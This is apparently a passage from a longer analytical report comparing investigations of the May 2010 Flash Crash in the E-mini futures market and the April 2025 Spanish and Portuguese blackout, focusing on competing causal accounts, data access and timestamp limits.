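A futures contract is an agreement to trade something on a later date at a price fixed today. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which was about $55,000 in May 2010. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on the electronic exchange of CME Group, a Chicago company.

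An exchange keeps unmatched orders in an order book, which lists how many contracts people are offering to buy or sell at each price. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and can wait in the book until somebody takes it. A market order trades immediately at the best prices in the book. Suppose the book holds orders to buy 300 contracts at 1,100 points and another 300 at 1,099.75. A market order to sell 100 contracts leaves the price at 1,100, while an order to sell 500 pushes it down to 1,099.75. If most of the waiting buy orders disappear, selling the same 500 contracts can push the price down much further.

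Market makers help keep the order book full by offering to buy and sell at the same time. They earn the small difference between the two prices and avoid holding much for long. By 2010, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly, did much of this work, but nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to do it.

Arbitrage couples markets very tightly. SPY is a fund that trades like a share and follows the same index as the E-mini. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, an arbitrage program buys the E-mini and sells SPY, or the underlying shares, until the price gap closes. A fall in the E-mini in Chicago therefore reaches the stock exchanges within milliseconds, through firms that own neither market.

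### From 2:32 to 3:08

Worries about European government debt had been pushing prices down all day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, an asset manager's program began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect the firm's shareholdings against a further fall. Regulators did not name the firm, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, and later research names it too.

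The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their staff published a joint report on 30 September 2010, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces much of its account. The seller's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

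High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrage programs bought the first contracts. The arbitrage programs sold SPY and individual shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

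By 2:45:28 the book held orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The market was trading nearly 4,000 contracts a second, so the remaining orders amounted to about a quarter of a second's trading. At that moment CME's software paused trading for five seconds, as it did whenever the next trades would have set off a chain of automatic sell orders and moved the price by more than six points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

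Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Some market makers had in effect withdrawn, leaving only "stub quotes" at absurd prices such as one cent. They posted these because a rule required them to always quote a price, and did not expect anyone to accept them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

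Differences between the exchanges' safeguards may have made the crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving fast, but other exchanges carried on, and orders moved to them. CME Group showed in its analysis that Accenture and Procter & Gamble kept falling in this way while the E-mini was rising. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers and softened the fall. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) records both opinions.

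### A feedback loop with several owners

People who design programs to sell at a fixed share of volume assume that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading that afternoon was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. According to *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014), the high-frequency programs' trades with one another raised the volume, so the seller's program sold faster, which gave the other programs more contracts to pass around.

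A simple calculation shows how strong such a loop can be. Suppose that all unrelated trading comes to N contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times, including the first sale, before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If the program sells 9% of the volume V, then

V = N + 0.09mV, so V = N/(1 − 0.09m)

With N = 20,000, the program settles at about 2,000 sales a minute if every buyer keeps the contract (m = 1), about 3,300 if each contract changes hands five times, and 18,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times, sales never settle and keep growing until the program runs out of contracts. The real programs were more complicated, but their selling rules also did not depend on price, so a falling price did nothing to slow their sales.

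None of the owners could see the whole loop. The exchange published prices and volumes but not the identities of traders, so the asset manager could not tell how much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to one another. The high-frequency firms did not know how many contracts the asset manager still had to sell.

The regulators' best evidence against the selling rule was an earlier sale by the same firm. Within the previous year, it had sold at least as many E-minis in a single day, using a mixture of human traders and programs that took account of price and time. According to the joint report, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that day, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. However, this is a single case, and the market was already under much more strain on 6 May.

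### What each study could measure

The joint report treated the large sale as the trigger, the nervous market as a background condition, and the circulation of contracts and the disappearance of buyers as factors that amplified the fall. Readers simplified this in different ways. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit", while the trade publication WatersTechnology ran the headline *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

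CME Group (2010) objected the day after publication. It said that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when the price fell fastest. It favored the bad news from Europe as an explanation for the crash, and it wanted the stock exchanges to adopt trading pauses like its own.

The program's percentage of trading volume can understate its effect on the market, because contracts that change hands many times inflate the volume without adding any lasting buyers. A better comparison is with the number of contracts that market makers and high-frequency traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts in the four days to 6 May. The program had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. Its share of volume may also have been less than 5% partly because it based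 its sales on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles in a minute, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new.

CME's better argument was that more than half of the 75,000 contracts were sold while the price was rising. The joint report's figures are consistent with this, since the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause and roughly 7,000 a minute after it. So heavy selling by this program was not enough to make the price fall when buyers were present. It may still have been necessary for the crash, but any explanation also has to account for why the buyers disappeared and then returned.

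Kirilenko and colleagues studied the traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers. They had a record of every regular E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each account. To avoid defining groups by what they did in the crash, they used the first three days to pick out accounts that traded often without building up large holdings, then divided these into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The market makers' pattern changed on 6 May, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change when prices fell.

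High-frequency trading may still have done harm. In ordinary conditions these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, which could do more damage when few other buyers were left. In a draft of December 2010, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues wrote that high-frequency trading appeared to have worsened the fall. The published version focuses on the unchanged pattern. The study is also not an independent check on the joint report, because the regulators based part of their account of the E-mini on its first version, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

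Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* examines whether the connection between markets broke, which a study of one market cannot show. They had prices at intervals of 25 milliseconds and, unusually, Waddell & Reed's own records of the sale. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, prices for the same asset began to differ across markets just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. If arbitrage had stopped working, a large seller in Chicago could reach only the buyers in Chicago.

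Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive", which seems right, because arbitrage firms may have stopped trading when they saw the same danger as everyone else. In that case, the gaps in prices were an early symptom. Menkveld and Yueshen's access to the seller's records did help with a narrower dispute. The data company Nanex had argued from public market data that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately, but the records showed that about half of its orders were market orders.

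Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, used data with no account names but much finer timing. They noticed that reports of SPY trades were reaching the public feed with a growing delay, which began at about the same time as the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed started to label the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens. But the late label and CME's five-second pause came so close together that either could have helped the recovery, or the pause might have made the label possible. Aldrich and colleagues present this explanation as preliminary, since the delay might be a result of very fast trading.

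### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

Nearly five years after the crash, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader whom none of these explanations had mentioned, of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport in London. A large order to sell makes other traders think that the price is about to fall. If they react by selling, the spoofer can buy at a lower price and then cancel the false order.

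Sarao faced 22 criminal counts. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) described these as charges that he had contributed to the crash, while the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016) described his admission more narrowly, as placing large orders on one side of the market to give a false impression of interest. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government catch other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

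Sarao's conviction settled whether he had broken the law, but not what caused the crash. Spoofing is defined by what the trader intends to do with the order, so it is an offence even if the market hardly moves. Because he pleaded guilty, there was also no trial at which the two sides' experts could test each other's account of the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested part of the government's case. An expert working for the authorities had found that large imbalances between buy and sell orders affected later prices, even when the orders were far from the current price. Aldrich and colleagues confirmed that sell orders had piled up far from the current price in the hour before the crash, as expected from Sarao's conduct. But on the days they sampled, such distant orders had little or no relationship to later price movements. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without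 his orders, though they could not rule out that some trading programs were monitoring distant orders and withdrew because of them.

They also argued that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen a crash, even if his orders turned out to be necessary for it. This might matter a great deal to a court deciding how far to hold him responsible, but it has no bearing on what moved the price.

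If an inquiry looks for a breach of the rules, as in the cold store example, Sarao is a better candidate for the root cause than the asset manager, whose sale CME considered legitimate. But a lawful order can do as much damage as an unlawful one. Another problem with both explanations is that similar conduct had not caused a crash before. The asset manager and others had made sales of similar size, and prosecutors accused Sarao of spoofing over several years.

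More than one of the explanations could be true, since one crash can have a trigger and several amplifiers. The table below gives the role each would have played and the evidence that could help show whether it did.

| Explanation | Role in the crash | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Large automated sale | Trigger | Sales of the same size and speed on calm days, and slower ones on nervous days |
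| Bad news and a nervous market | Background condition | Equally nervous days without such a sale |
| High-frequency trading | Amplifier | The programs' code, run against the same orders at different speeds |
| Failure of arbitrage | Amplifier | Account records from both markets showing whether arbitrage firms withdrew before prices fell or afterwards |
| Late reports of trades | Amplifier or symptom | The data feeds each firm used and its rules for stopping when prices looked old |
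| Spoofing | Background condition, or trigger if it set off the first withdrawals | Whether any large program reacted to orders far from the current price |

Aldrich and colleagues give a partial answer about the nervous market. On 9 August 2011 investors were also under severe strain, and CME handled more messages than on any day before. For much of the same hour, the price of the E-mini followed a path similar to that of 6 May 2010, but it did not crash. A nervous, busy market is therefore not enough by itself to cause a crash. Answering the other rows mostly requires information that only the owners of the programs had.

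### Who had the records

Twelve days after the crash, the regulators' staff complained that the collection of trading data was "neither standardized nor fully automated". Share trading had spread across many venues in a few years. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1% of trading in the shares it listed in 2005, but only 25.1% in 2009. The rest took place on other exchanges, in about 32 private venues that did not display their orders, and inside more than 200 brokerage firms.

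No single record followed orders across the markets. One system recorded orders in shares listed on Nasdaq, another recorded orders in shares listed in New York, and every exchange also had its own records. A request for the New York data could take ten days. For futures, the CFTC could demand information directly from traders. It did so from more than 40 large traders, and by 18 May it had received more than 307,000 files.

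Imprecise timestamps caused a different problem. The account records that Kirilenko and colleagues used gave the time only to the nearest second. A sequence number put trades within each second in order, but only inside one market. To see whether Chicago or New Jersey moved first, a researcher needs comparable clocks in both places, and timestamps to the nearest second are too coarse. The CME and Nasdaq computers were about 1,100 kilometres apart in 2010, a distance that light covers in about four milliseconds. Aldrich and colleagues could follow signals between the two markets because CME stamped its public data to the millisecond and Nasdaq to the nanosecond, both using satellite time. Unlike the account records, though, these data did not show who was trading.

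Records of completed trades also leave out cancelled orders, which make up most orders, so they miss the orders that a spoofer places intending to cancel. The CFTC's staff had at first looked most closely at the ten largest holders on each side of the E-mini market, a sensible way to find a large seller but not a spoofer. After the joint report came out, an analyst told WatersTechnology that "there was no market manipulation".

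Outsiders could do little to check any of this. The law generally stopped the CFTC from disclosing information about individual traders, and CME Group (2015) gave a similar reason for not discussing Sarao's trading. In the same statement, CME Group said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the regulators' joint report, whose account of the crash begins with a sale of futures.

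### The Consolidated Audit Trail

When the crash happened, SEC staff were already working on a remedy, a single database called the Consolidated Audit Trail that would track every order from the moment a broker received it until it was executed or cancelled. In May 2010 they expected the database to provide most of the data needed to reconstruct such a crash in real time, and the rest within days.

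The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012. It told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to design and run the system together, and it dropped real-time reporting in favour of a next-morning deadline. It approved their plan in 2016, and brokers began to report orders in 2020, ten years after the crash.

The cost rose far above the original estimate. According to SEC figures in PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), it was estimated at $55.8 million a year in 2016, and the budget was more than $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026. In 2023 the SEC approved a way of sharing the cost, which the American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged in court.

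They won in July 2025, when the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the funding order. The ruling left the system itself intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). One reason for the decision, according to National Law Review's *Court Sends SEC Back to the Drawing Board* (2025), was that the exchanges and FINRA could pass their entire share of the cost to brokers while keeping control of the budget. The other was that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. Proposals for shared logs of AI agents' actions raise the same question of who should pay.

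The exchanges have suggested ways of saving money, such as no longer collecting market makers' quotes for options, which are numerous and expensive to store. But anyone investigating another crash would want to know when market makers withdrew, and in the options market these quotes are the most direct evidence.

Other critics object to collecting the data at all. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) calls the system illegal, arguing that Congress never authorised it, and describes its cost as a tax on investors. A database of everyone's trades is also an attractive target for thieves. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and years of birth of most individual customers. Investigators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer across several brokers, but they must ask a broker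 for the person's name.

The system was still running in 2026, but its future was in doubt. In February the SEC declined to act immediately to stop the system's operators from spending money collected under the cancelled funding plan (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). In April it asked the public for comments on almost every aspect of the system, including funding, purpose, governance, scope, security and civil liberties (Deloitte, 2026, *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail*). Meanwhile the same two challengers brought another case against the SEC in the same court. On 28 May the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, filed a brief supporting them. SIFMA, the securities industry's main association, also backed them and supported suspending the disputed order in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

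If a crash like that of 6 May happened again, the audit trail would give investigators a much better record of the stock market, including cancelled orders. It would not settle every question of timing, because the plan allows brokers' clocks to differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, more than ten times as long as a signal takes to travel from Chicago to New Jersey. The audit trail's limited coverage is a bigger problem. XBRL International's *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes the system as tracking orders and trades in shares and options, but the E-mini is a futures contract. Investigators would still have to separately obtain the records of the futures market, where the crash began, and match them to the rest.

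## The Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators and the successor to UCTE.) Unlike the Italian blackout of 2003, which began with overloaded lines, this one happened because voltage was too high, partly because lines carried too little power.

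A European panel of 49 experts investigated for ten months and concluded that the blackout had no single cause. The grid operator Red Eléctrica and the generating companies kept arguing after the panel's report, partly because the panel had no power to decide who was liable and partly because some of the records it needed did not exist.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), but the actual voltage varies by place and from minute to minute. Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so power stations have relays that disconnect them when the voltage passes a set level. This overvoltage protection protects the station, but the grid loses the station's power and any other services it was providing.

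Unlike frequency, which is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, voltage is local, so operators have to control it near where it is too high or too low. They do this mainly with reactive power, which is measured in megavars (MVAr). Reactive power is a measure of the energy exchanged between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment on an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage.

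A long power line produces a fairly steady amount of reactive power whenever it is energised, and absorbs more as its current increases. A lightly loaded line can therefore produce more than it absorbs, which pushes the voltage up.

Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, control-room staff switched these by hand. Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power automatically as the voltage changes. Spanish rules instead required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power in a constant ratio to the useful power they produced. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant that absorbs reactive power takes in about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW it produces. If its output halves, its absorption halves too, however high the voltage is.

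### From an oscillation to a blackout

From 12:03 to 12:08, power, voltage and frequency in Spain and Portugal oscillated about 0.63 times a second. A slower oscillation involving much of the continent followed from 12:19 to 12:22. The Spanish and French operators responded under a shared protocol by connecting more lines in southern Spain, cutting exports to France, and setting a direct-current link between the two countries to transfer a fixed amount of power.

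These steps stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. The extra lines produced reactive power, and the smaller exports reduced the load on lines. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low at times during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

The voltage was still below 420 kV at 12:32:00. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants with a fixed power factor reduced their output by about 500 MW. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that at a power factor of 0.98 this would have removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. Then plants began to disconnect. The sizes of the three main losses in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and the more precise times come from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

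| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants producing 208 MW disconnect, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants producing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
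| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco opens because the frequency is too low |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

The three main losses totaled 2,010 MW. With the earlier 525 MW, Spain had lost more than 2,500 MW of generation by 12:33:18, while Portugal had not yet lost any.

The plants near Granada had been producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. When they disconnected, the grid almost instantly lost that absorption, probably more than it had lost through the entire earlier reduction in output. The voltage rose, and overvoltage relays disconnected other plants. Those plants had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again.

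An invented example shows how this kind of feedback works and how small a change can stop it. The voltage starts at 434 kV. Five plants each absorb 100 MVAr, and the voltage rises by 3 kV each time one of them disconnects.

| Plant | Its relay acts at | Voltage after it disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 434 kV | 437 kV |
| 2 | 436 kV | 440 kV |
| 3 | 439 kV | 443 kV |
| 4 | 442 kV | 446 kV |
| 5 | 445 kV | 449 kV |

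Suppose the grid operator has a device that absorbs an extra 50 MVAr within a fraction of a second of the first disconnection. The voltage then reaches only 435.5 kV, and the other four plants stay connected. A shunt reactor of the same size would not prevent the cascade if somebody needed a minute to switch it on. The cascade would also stop after one plant if the owner of plant 2 had set its relay to 438 kV. The operator's missing device and the owner's low setting both pass the counterfactual test, and different organisations are responsible for them.

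It is hard to say how much each disconnection in Spain contributed to the next, because the effect of losing a plant depends on its location and several other things can raise the voltage at the same time. The plants near Granada disconnected 19 seconds before the first ones in Badajoz. The disconnections resembled both a common-cause failure, because all the plants were exposed to high voltage from several sources, and a cascade, because each disconnection raised the voltage further for the plants still connected.

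The automatic defences could not help much. As the frequency fell, relays switched off pumps and then blocks of customers, as they had in Italy. Cutting demand is the right response to a shortage of power, but it leaves lines more lightly loaded, which can raise the voltage further. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) attributes the start of the blackout to voltage problems and the later break with France to frequency problems. The voltage disturbance stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance reached the whole continental grid.

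The panel and Red Eléctrica both concluded that a lack of inertia was not a root cause, although many people blamed it. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency, and solar panels have none. Red Eléctrica (2025) pointed out that both countries had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommended.

The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds. ENTSO-E's scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no recorded voltage violation that day, according to a chapter of the panel's final report that a blog reposted in March 2026. The scale was evidently not designed for high voltage that could cause a national blackout in less than 30 seconds.

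### The root cause tree

The panel presented its conclusions as a root cause tree, a diagram that traces the blackout back through the conditions that led to it. The panel did not sort these conditions by owner, so the right-hand column below adds who could have changed each one, based on the panel's descriptions and Digital Substation's summary.

| Branch | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| Little room between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which plants disconnect | Rule-makers, who permitted up to 435 kV in Spain (the limit in Portugal is 420 kV) |
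| Wind and solar plants did not respond to the voltage | Rule-makers, who required a fixed power factor |
| Conventional plants did not control the voltage effectively | Generators that missed their targets, and rule-makers, who set no standard for a fast response and no financial penalty |
| Shunt reactors needed manual switching and were not reconnected in time | Red Eléctrica |
| Lines were lightly loaded after the response to the oscillations | The Spanish and French grid operators, who followed an agreed protocol |
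| Plants disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power | Generators, many of whose relay settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs |
| Some plants changed their output very quickly | Generators, and rule-makers, who had not limited the rate of change |
| Small solar installations disconnected | Rule-makers, who did not require them to stay connected, and distributors, who could not see their output in real time |

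The distributors have the smallest share in this table, but because they lacked information, the panel could only estimate how much rooftop solar power disconnected, relying partly on one inverter company's reports. The panel also could not tell whether the 317 MW increase in net demand before the first large loss came from solar panels switching off or people using more power.

Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's chair, told journalists that "there is no single cause" (Euronews, 2026). That is true of most large failures, including this one. The tree is more useful because it shows how the causes combined. For example, the high voltage limit would have been less dangerous if more plants had been able to respond to the voltage, and the slow reactors would have mattered less if the limit had been lower.

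The branch on conventional plants has received the most attention. The rules gave each plant a target range for its reactive power and required it to stay within that range at least 75% of the time. Some plants did not meet this requirement. But a plant could also have been outside its range at 12:32 without breaking the rule, because the rule did not specify when the remaining 25% could occur.

Red Eléctrica (2026) emphasised the final report's simulations, which panel members from outside the company ran. According to its statement, they showed that the blackout would not have happened if the plants in question had absorbed more reactive power. This is good evidence that the plants' behaviour contributed to the blackout, but not that it mattered more than the other factors. Simulations with more reactors connected, or with wind and solar plants controlling the voltage, might also have ended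 without a blackout. If the simulated plants absorbed more reactive power than the rules required, the result is also only weak evidence that the plants' breaches caused the blackout.

Albustami and Taha report from the panel's findings that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment could have held the voltage down by then. Operators could have helped earlier, when they chose how many reactors to leave connected and which plants to have running.

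Albustami and Taha propose a method for operators to detect the danger before that point. Standard security checks calculate the voltage on the transmission grid after each possible loss, but the relays that disconnect plants may measure voltage elsewhere, inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer. Near Granada, for example, a relay on the 220 kV side of a transformer acted while the transmission grid was at 417.9 kV, an unremarkable value. Their method estimates the voltage at each relay and predicts which plants will disconnect next. They tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes on which they reproduced the mechanism of the blackout. The method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the relays' response time, and no plant it classified as safe then disconnected.

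*The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) presents a method for the next step, calculating how much fast-acting reactive power a grid needs, and where, to stop such a cascade. Both methods need information about relays that belong to other companies. Albustami and Taha allow for missing information by putting bounds on unknown values and listing the plants whose data are too poor to support any conclusion, but an operator who knows very few of the relay settings would have many plants on that list.

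### Data that the owners withheld or never had

The panel had a legal mandate to investigate but no direct access to the records of Spain's generators and distributors. It wrote to Red Eléctrica, setting out the law and asking for help obtaining the records. Red Eléctrica replied that the companies were reluctant to share the data and said that they had a legal duty of confidentiality.

On 28 May 2025, a month after the blackout, ENTSO-E wrote to Sara Aagesen, the Spanish minister responsible for energy. The letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), warned of delays. ENTSO-E offered to take the data from Red Eléctrica, from the government's own inquiry or directly from the owners, and promised to keep them strictly confidential and use them only for the investigation.

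The companies also complained. In early June the head of Eurelectric, a European electricity lobby group, said that Red Eléctrica and ENTSO-E were not sharing data about the blackout and that the panel had excluded the distributors' associations (Rinaldi, 2025, *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds*). Both complaints could be justified, because the grid operator had measurements of the transmission grid, the companies had measurements of their own equipment, and neither could check the other's account without the other's measurements.

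The Spanish government published its own report in mid-June. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel will review the reports on the 28th April blackout* (2025), it included data from all the relevant parties in Spain. ENTSO-E's panel was still collecting data at that point. ENTSO-E (2025) could not confirm that every party had provided some data until the panel met on 15 July, and the panel then had to assess whether the latest data were complete and good enough to use.

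Some information was still missing when the panel published its factual report on 3 October, although Portugal and France had supplied theirs on time. Gouverneur (2025) acknowledged in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, a presentation of the report, that the difficulties in Spain had put the panel behind its original, more ambitious timetable.

Many plants have fault recorders, which save the voltage, current and relay actions around a disturbance. The panel asked for these recordings to find out why particular plants had disconnected before the blackout. For some plants, it could not identify the cause because recordings were missing, according to a passage of its final report reproduced in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). The owners "all cited the lack of fault record data" as their reason for not providing them.

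In October the panel did not know why either group of plants in Badajoz had disconnected, or what caused most of the losses in the following second. Its overall explanation does not depend on every recording, because measurements from the transmission grid show the voltage climbing as the plants disconnected, and some relays are known to have acted on high voltage. But one of the other plants could have disconnected for an unrelated reason, such as a fault in its own software, and still appear in the tree as part of an overvoltage cascade.

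The gap also affects judgements about who broke the rules. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements, while Red Eléctrica counts at least nine. Both figures are minimums. A plant without a recording is hard to include, which gives its owner an advantage over one whose recorder worked and showed a badly set relay. There may be innocent reasons for a missing recording, however. S&P Global reported that Red Eléctrica's final data for the day were delayed because its measuring equipment had failed when the power went out. (Later in the report come experiments that measure how much missing records harm a diagnosis.)

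### How two clocks can reverse a cause and its effect

Even complete recordings might not have shown the order of events. Many disconnections happened within a very short time, and the panel warned that not all the data had timestamps accurate enough to show their exact sequence. UCTE's committee had given a similar warning about the Italian blackout.

In a hypothetical example, two solar farms, Dogwood and Elm, have different owners. Dogwood disconnects first. The voltage rises, and Elm's relay disconnects Elm 0.2 seconds after Dogwood. Dogwood's clock is 0.15 seconds fast and Elm's is 0.12 seconds slow, so their timestamps show Elm disconnecting first.

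| Solar farm | True time | Clock error | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | 12:33:16.500 | 0.150 s fast | 12:33:16.650 |
| Elm | 12:33:16.700 | 0.120 s slow | 12:33:16.580 |

An investigator who combines the two recordings finds that Elm disconnected 0.07 seconds before Dogwood. Elm's owner has to explain why its plant started the trouble, while Dogwood's owner can say that its relay only reacted. Both recorders worked, and neither company altered its recording.

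If every clock is within e seconds of the true time, the recorded gap between two events can be off by up to 2e, so their order is certain only if the recorded gap is larger than 2e. With clocks as poor as Dogwood's, 2e is 0.3 seconds. The two disconnections in Badajoz were recorded at 12:33:16.460 and 12:33:16.820, which is 0.36 seconds apart, so their order would be certain even with such clocks. Several more disconnections followed in five provinces between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18.020. Some of these must have been much closer together, and the same clocks could easily record them in the wrong order.

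One remedy is to use phasor measurement units on the transmission grid, outside both plants. They take their time from satellites and can show the step in voltage that each disconnection causes. However, each value they report comes from a short stretch of the electrical wave, not a single instant. At the time of the first disconnection in Badajoz, the reported voltage was 435.4 kV, just above Spain's limit, but the panel cautioned that this figure might already include the effect of the disconnection. The high voltage may have caused the disconnection or partly resulted from it, depending on a difference of a few hundredths of a second. The answer matters a lot to the plant's owner, because a relay that acts before the voltage reaches the required level has acted wrongly.

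### Four accounts

Red Eléctrica published its own analysis in the same week of June 2025 as the Spanish government's report, and denied any failure. In October, the panel's factual report pointed to a voltage surge as the immediate cause, as earlier inquiries had, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Sanchez Molina, in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, found that the panel's report fundamentally agreed with the government's account, while Red Eléctrica said the report supported its own analysis. The report could fit both accounts because it described the sequence of events but not the root causes.

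Red Eléctrica had scheduled a power station in Andalusia to run all day on 28 April, but its owner declared it unavailable the evening before. Another power station replaced it overnight. In the morning, after security assessments, Red Eléctrica decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. One more conventional plant in the south could have absorbed reactive power near where the cascade began.

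Red Eléctrica replies that the panel's final report does not list its scheduling among the causes, and that every analysis showed the grid meeting the required security standards. It also says that more than 40 conventional units were required to control the voltage dynamically that day. But the panel found that the rules for these units' reactive power did not specify any dynamic behaviour. If so, Red Eléctrica was counting on a response that the rules had never properly defined. Meeting the security standards is also weaker evidence of security than it seems, because the usual calculations ignore the overvoltage relays inside plants. Red Eléctrica could have followed its rules and still had too little control over the voltage.

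Red Eléctrica's other main argument is that it operates the grid to survive any single loss (the N-1 rule), whereas at least nine incorrect disconnections amounted to "at least an N-9". No operator plans for nine independent losses within seconds, but these losses were not independent if one rising voltage caused them, and Red Eléctrica was partly responsible for the grid's ability to limit that voltage. The argument is much stronger for plants whose relays disconnected them while the voltage was still within the permitted range.

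The companies that generate power emphasize the role of the rules and the operator. In October 2025, several industry associations said in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025) that a lack of voltage control was a key theme of the factual report. They objected that renewable plants had not been legally allowed to help control voltage, and the panel's tree supports this objection. At a hearing in the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house, a speaker said that companies including Iberdrola had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and on the same morning. Such warnings would weaken any claim that the danger was unforeseeable, but they would not excuse a generator that absorbed too little reactive power or had set its relays wrongly.

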